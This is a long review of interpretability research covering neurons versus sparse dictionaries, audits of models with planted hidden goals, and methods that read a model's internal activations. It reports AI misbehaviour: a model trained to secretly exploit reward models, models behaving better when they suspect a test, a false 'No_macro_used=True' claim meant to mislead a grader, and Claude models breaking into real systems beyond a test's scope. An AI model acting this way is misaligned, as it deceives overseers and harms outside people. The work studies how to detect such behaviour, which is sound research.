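A neuron can only add or subtract varying amounts of a fixed vector, w_down. When the gate is open, the activation is roughly gu, which equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4. If the two weight vectors have similar lengths, the neuron is therefore most positive for inputs along w_gate + w_up and most negative for inputs along w_gate − w_up. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Cammarata calls the two signs poles.

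Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look more specialized. A neuron that was positive for Texas and negative for commas would respond to two unrelated things, but each of its poles would respond to only one. The gate also rarely brings the activation to exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how strong an activation must be before it counts.

### Small circuits made of neurons

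In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons could replace SAE latents in circuits. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed the rest at their average activations.

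About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb, and holding only those 200 at fixed activations removed nearly all of it. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, whose axes are arbitrary because the residual stream can be rotated. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap, making the circuits about as small as those made of SAE latents.

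Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups similar to those in Claude. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

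These interventions show that some neurons have clear and predictable effects. A small circuit shows that one task depends on few neurons, but each of those neurons may still have several meanings in other contexts. Size is also a problem, since the Dallas circuit has 234 other neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

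### Neurons inside transcoders

To learn what transcoders find that the neurons don't already provide, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for features whose read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. They were much rarer in early layers.

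The features that matched single neurons were also the most reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those corresponded to single neurons. The layer has 20,480 poles.

They then compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to tiny changes in the input, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The whole transcoder and the neuron-like features alone each scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. The transcoder therefore matched the layer's local behavior poorly, and most of the match came from copies of neurons.

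### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata's essay makes the broadest claim, though it is presented as a working hypothesis. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and then judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

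This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause unrelated concepts to share neurons in that network. If it had, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have helped so much, and shrinking the network should have produced stranger mixtures of concepts.

Cammarata also withdraws a famous example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata argues that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

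For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata and his four co-authors on the essay's technical companion all work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the claim. But Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did their work at Anthropic, so the case for neurons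 doesn't depend on Goodfire alone.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far.

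### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on which concepts count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In what the essay calls recursive generalization, a neuron comes to detect new things by building on what it already detects. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

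Watching a neuron during training can show that it did grow this way. Without that history, the idea is too flexible, because a person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on choices such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing, and warns against relying too much on that number.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses a less subjective definition. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier components activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado"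 end in the same letters, a person might count this as one job or two, but the different connections are a reason to count two.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

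Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors and found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This largely answers the objection that a neuron with mixed inputs must also have mixed effects. But the lens can only find concepts that have their own token, so it may miss a second concept that has none. The figure also excludes neurons that write one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the two are never written at the same time.

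### How much the weak activations matter

Most of the evidence for readable neurons concerns their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a language model could tell which passages activate the same neuron. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came only from the top activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A clear description of a neuron's strongest examples can therefore be wrong about the rest, as with the Arabic latent.

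Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak activations hardly matter. They removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. However, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to cutting the pretraining compute by 73%. The figures for a much larger model would differ, but a 2.9% rise may not be negligible.

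The 92.2% also excludes neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token in each layer alongside a few chosen experts and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%. When the neurons to keep are chosen from all the active ones, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

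The same post repeated the test on 23 open models, keeping just enough neurons in each to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the models without separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
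| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share in Gemma 3 falling from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed rose in every family, so a full account of one token gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is clear. This is compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, which only had to explain a choice between two verb forms, because preserving the probabilities of all possible next tokens takes far more neurons.

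Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. If a neuron would respond to both city names and programming languages, but its expert only receives tokens about places, it will appear to respond only to cities. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity came from this sorting of tokens. The post doesn't include tests on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It also doesn't include a test of the 90% figure, although a study of that is planned.

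### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A language model then used each description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate at telling activating passages from random text.

Distinguishing a neuron's active passages from random text is an easy test of its description. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and predictions based on its description are right for 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. In 100,000 passages, these predictions would correctly identify 95 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly select 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the selected passages would be active. Random passages can also fail to reveal that a description is too broad, as with the latent for "don't stop". Passages on closely related subjects would be a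 harder test.

Their simulation test is stricter because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values a language model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be undone, the simulation would undo about 5.8. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but they concern strong activations, mainly the top and bottom 3%.

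Another common test measures how well a neuron separates examples that contain a phrase from examples that don't, but a neuron can do this almost perfectly and still represent something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases and got an average AUROC of 0.988. Yet the passage that activated each chosen neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top passage contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

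In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using descriptions of what activates them and what they write, without labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

All these tests depend on the text researchers choose. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire results but points out that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations. It is also unknown how well the findings apply to companies' private models.

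### Whether readable neurons rule out superposition

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. They can also come from the rotated features described earlier, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, such as features that a network stores non-linearly. Cammarata's results weaken the case further by offering another explanation for some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. Superposition can also occur in a network whose neurons are readable.

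If a layer stores features as directions and each pole of a neuron has exactly one feature, then n neurons can hold at most 2n features. When a neuron's two poles represent unrelated features, those features share one dimension. This is a simple kind of superposition, but an audit that counts poles separately would not detect it. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored four features this way, as two opposite pairs.

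The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons that write to it. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another. If most neurons write distinct concepts, their directions must overlap, so readable neurons would make superposition in the residual stream more likely. This conclusion is weaker if many neurons write the same concept, as the groups in the Dallas circuit suggest.

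A concept can also depend on a combination of neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", they found three polysemantic neurons involved in one layer and no neuron just for red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded more selectively to the color. They take this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a dictionary can resolve, though they are unsure how much the model uses such features.

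The evidence from image networks is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, more completely than single neurons did and were easier to interpret. This doesn't contradict the essay's claim about newer networks, because AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making InceptionV1's neurons easier to interpret. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

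## Audits of planted flaws and released models

Most of the evidence so far concerns single neurons, directions or prompts. In an audit, auditors examine a whole model for unwanted behavior and try to find its cause. They can learn a lot by prompting the model and reading transcripts, so reading its activations or weights is worth the extra work only if it reveals something true that those methods miss. Researchers have tested this by planting flaws in models and seeing who can find them. Companies have also described what they found inside models they had released or were about to release.

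### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have the secret goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model is a second network that companies often use in place of human raters to score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

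According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic first pretrained the model on text that included made-up documents about a nonexistent paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. The model also acted on biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 habits.

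Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the behavior. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the goal.

This shows that access helps, but not how much reading the internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents repeat the investigation. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one whose training text lacked the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

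### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on generic text only, to test whether internals could help without the training data. They gave different combinations of tools to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew its behaviors exploited known biases in reward models, not just notice a behavior such as adding chocolate to unlikely recipes.

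In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and applied the NLA to the reply. Some descriptions referred to the behavior as an instance of known reward model biases. In a separate check on nine prompts, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study by name. Noqta's short summary of the research puts the success rate at 12% to 15% for agents with NLAs and under 3% for the baselines. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward model bias.

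The NLA's advantage is clear, but the agents still failed most of the time. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 runs would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one success. But in a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the 20 reports to believe.

The researchers also knew from earlier work that a particular layer had a feature for reward model bias, and they trained the NLA on that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the underlying idea. And because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, its weights already contained some information from the made-up documents. A mention of the Oxford study may therefore have come from those weights rather than the activation, though it would be just as useful to an auditor.

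The grading may have favored NLAs slightly as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to an earlier rubric so that reports could earn credit for evidence from model internals, because the old rubric undervalued reports that reached the right answer this way. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports graded by hand.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and NLAs didn't help them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data instead, and NLAs helped these agents. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd behavior to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

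### Other planted flaws

Testing a method on one model doesn't show how well it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behavior. An AI agent investigated them with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write diverse prompts, which requires no access to the investigated model's weights or activations.

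Models that learned their flaw from synthetic documents were also much easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior, and better training against confessing the flaw made audits harder. The model in the 2025 game learned about its biases from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

Planted flaws may also leave unusually clear traces. When researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow subject, the change in its activations can reveal that subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. For example, amplifying this change in a model trained on false facts about baking made it give recipes in unrelated conversations. A flaw that develops gradually during varied training may not leave as clear a trace.

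Shone and Dunlap used the differences between a fine-tuned model and the original to find the neurons responsible for planted behaviors. Some of their models had backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviors, and the researchers also built methods that find them from the weights. The comparison needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that ordinary safety tests cover only risks people have already thought of, which is a reason to compare models even when no one suspects a particular flaw.

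Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Looking inside the model is important here because a test score can be equally low whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked.

### Whether Claude suspected a test

Nobody has a list of the flaws in a released model, so auditors need other ways to check what they find. Recent models make this harder because they can recognize a test and behave better during it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose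 to about 8%. The transcripts alone had made the model look safer than it was, although some of the increase could be a side effect of changing the activations. Nanda and colleagues call ruling this out a core difficulty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't put into words. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript of this test, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle or mention a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

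The researchers then measured awareness of being tested across 16 sets of tests. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the transcript as aware if a language model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to being tested. On 10 of the 16 sets, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Of 50 real coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

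They couldn't check the results against the model's actual beliefs, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected:

- Adding the direction for awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic left the measure the same or lower on all 11 sets they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

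The first check is weaker than it seems because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The descriptions might mention tests simply because the NLA detects the added direction. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but also removes formatting typical of benchmarks. The NLA may therefore be detecting partly that a text looks like a benchmark, which isn't quite the same as detecting that the model represents the text as a test.

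The percentages are also hard to interpret. With 50 tokens per transcript, a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

Misses could be counted only on the blackmail test, where Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it. The measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long reply, which explains some of the misses, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. A low score is therefore not good evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

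### Explaining odd behavior before release

The best-confirmed finding from these audits concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but NLA descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". This suggests that the word did not cause the switch. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are strong confirmation because anyone with access to the data can check them without trusting the NLA.

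In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception about the tool's output. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, which the researchers interpret as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had already worked out the answer, since latents for a number ending in 91 influenced the answer more than those for one ending in 92. The claim that it did not plan to mislead is less certain, because NLAs can miss things.

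An audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used NLAs to look for the motive behind a false statement. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. The false statement was already visible in the transcript, so the NLAs added only the apparent reason for it.

Researchers also tried the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens listed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers already knew about these flaws, so the results don't show how often the lens would reveal unknown ones.

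In alignment tests, the lens found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's output mentioned nothing of the kind. It also found "fake" and "fictional", and removing those concepts from the activations sometimes brought out malicious behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. Removing concepts gives better evidence than the words alone, but it could have the same side effects as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that the researchers also concede that a model might carry out well-practiced misbehavior without any sign of it in the part of the activations that the lens reads.

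### Security incidents in 2026

Auditors have also investigated real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

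Anthropic found its four incidents by searching transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. For the second search, Anthropic started with 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. NLAs are much too slow for a search like this and are practical only for studying transcripts already picked out, so they can't show how many incidents a search has missed.

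Reading internals is more useful for explaining why a model acted. The same commands could come from a model that believed it was in a simulation or from one that had realized the target was real and continued anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) names both investigations as work Anthropic's interpretability team has invested in, and writes that they often depend on what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context influenced it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A transcript can show the harmful act, but claims about motives are harder to confirm. Evidence from activations has the same limits here as in the tests of Opus 4.6.

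### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete explanation of neural networks and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues write that progress toward the earlier goal, including their own, had been disappointing. Sparse dictionaries still leave large errors that show no sign of shrinking to zero. Backup components make ablations hard to interpret. Modern AI agents also take many steps and use tools, so explaining their behavior requires much more than explaining how they choose one token.

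The team also regrets how it measured its progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. The team says it learned more from practical tests, such as the comparisons with ordinary probes. On Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts.

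The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The auditing game is one example of such a task, because finding a hidden goal requires understanding the model. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can optimize too hard for such a task. For instance, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and still fail on actual deception.

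Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into research on how models think and how they generalize from training.

One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes transcripts less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing need to explain incidents like those of 2026.

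### Arguments for continuing to reverse-engineer networks

Nanda and colleagues consider trying to fully reverse-engineer networks one bet among several. They don't say anyone should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time, but they want researchers to judge it by the same practical results as other approaches.

Some critics think this standard is the problem. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Valuable science can lack an obvious use at first, as the historical examples show, but that doesn't mean this research program will succeed.

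*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that researchers compare methods that read internals with methods that don't, even though reading internals takes extra work. The methods that survive may therefore be the ones that score well rather than the ones that explain the most. The post also argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an NLA's description, and that the description may be invented. The Russian example partly answers this, since the NLA led researchers to a real fault in the training data. But the objection is harder to answer when an NLA describes a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because nobody can confirm the suspicion independently.

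Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give another reason to keep studying mechanisms. A model may be unable to put some information, such as a backdoor's trigger, into words even when mechanistic methods can detect it. An audit that relied on verbal descriptions could miss the flaw.

Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. If most neurons are as readable as the essay claims, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than DeepMind's team believes, and AI agents could run experiments on the neurons at scale. Researchers would still have to deal with backup components and agents that work over many steps.

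## What the methods leave unread

Researchers who disagree about whether to keep reverse-engineering networks also disagree about how much remains unexplained and whether it could ever be explained. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers have measured some parts of this gap and have proved or argued that others will be hard to close.

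### The part of an activation that dictionaries miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation x into a reconstruction x̂. The error, x − x̂, has no interpretation, and researchers call it dark matter. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as dictionaries grow, but that the curve that best fits their results levels off above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the activation using a single matrix B and a constant c:

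x − x̂ ≈ Bx + c

Predicting an SAE's error by applying a matrix to the activation works well when the dictionary lacks a direction. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the first entry of an activation but has no latent for the second, so that (3, 2) becomes (3, 0) and (1, 5) becomes (1, 0). The errors are (0, 2) and (0, 5), and a matrix that copies the second entry predicts both exactly. A larger dictionary could learn the missing direction. But no matrix can exactly predict an error that appears only when two features are active together.

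In SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. As dictionaries for the middle layers grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues searched for better latent strengths for each activation, the total error fell slightly and the unpredictable part barely changed, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Restoring the unpredictable part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so it contains information the model uses.

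The unpredictable error might still shrink in dictionaries larger than those tested. Shi and colleagues point out that a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove that the error is irreducible, and that another method might recover what SAEs miss.

An idealized SAE provably loses information that is spread thinly over many directions. With the L1 penalty from the earlier shrinkage example, where λ was 0.4, the SAE subtracts 0.2 from each latent's strength and sets anything below 0.2 to zero. A component of length 1 along one latent's direction therefore keeps a strength of 0.8. If the same length is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the strength in each is only 0.1, and the SAE drops all of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that the recovered share falls exponentially with the number of directions. The paper suggests that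 this could affect reasoning, which varies in many small ways but often comes with the same cue words. An SAE might then learn latents for the cue words and miss the rest. The proof doesn't cover how real SAEs train.

Reconstruction scores can also hide how much is missing. In some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations, and SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

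unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For example, if w is 0.99 and the SAE leaves 0.1% of the total variance unexplained, it leaves about 10% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across all the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of this outside variance unexplained. Decomposing weights instead of activations also gives an incomplete account, as VPD's masked subcomponents recovered only 8% to 27% of a small model's pretraining compute.

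### Circles and curves

A dictionary can rebuild activations well without showing how its latents are related. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They also asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly despite having the circle, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

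*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that a point between Monday and Tuesday on the circle of weekdays means something like Monday night. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the point halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

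Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Their finding may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as color, but it shows that a smooth curve drawn through a few points can suggest meanings that the model doesn't use.

A count with many possible values is a better candidate for a real curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and changing the activation within them changed whether the model started a new line.

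The shape is a compromise between putting the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. On a straight line, either neighboring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need very long vectors. Separate perpendicular directions would take 150 dimensions.

### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used has ten latents for the counting curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and for most counts two are active together. Suppose, for example, that the counts from 40 to 60 lie evenly along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with one latent for each end. Count 50 is at about (0.71, 0.71), so the two latents together rebuild it exactly, each with a strength of about 0.71.

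If only one latent can be active, the best reconstruction of count 50 has a squared error of 0.5. Adding a latent for count 50 removes that error, but count 45 still has an error of about 0.15, so another latent would help there. The curve doesn't determine how many latents there should be or where they should go. Someone reading the latents one at a time would find separate detectors for "about 40 characters" and "about 50 characters", and might not realize that the model has a single counter.

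Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the explanation. They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity the curve represented, but doing so is much harder for concepts that don't correspond to a simple number. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models. Automatic descriptions of the latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting.

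An SAE could in principle represent every point on a curve with the same small group of latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* with five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as days, colors, temperatures and years. Rebuilding a curve took far more latents than the curve had dimensions. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

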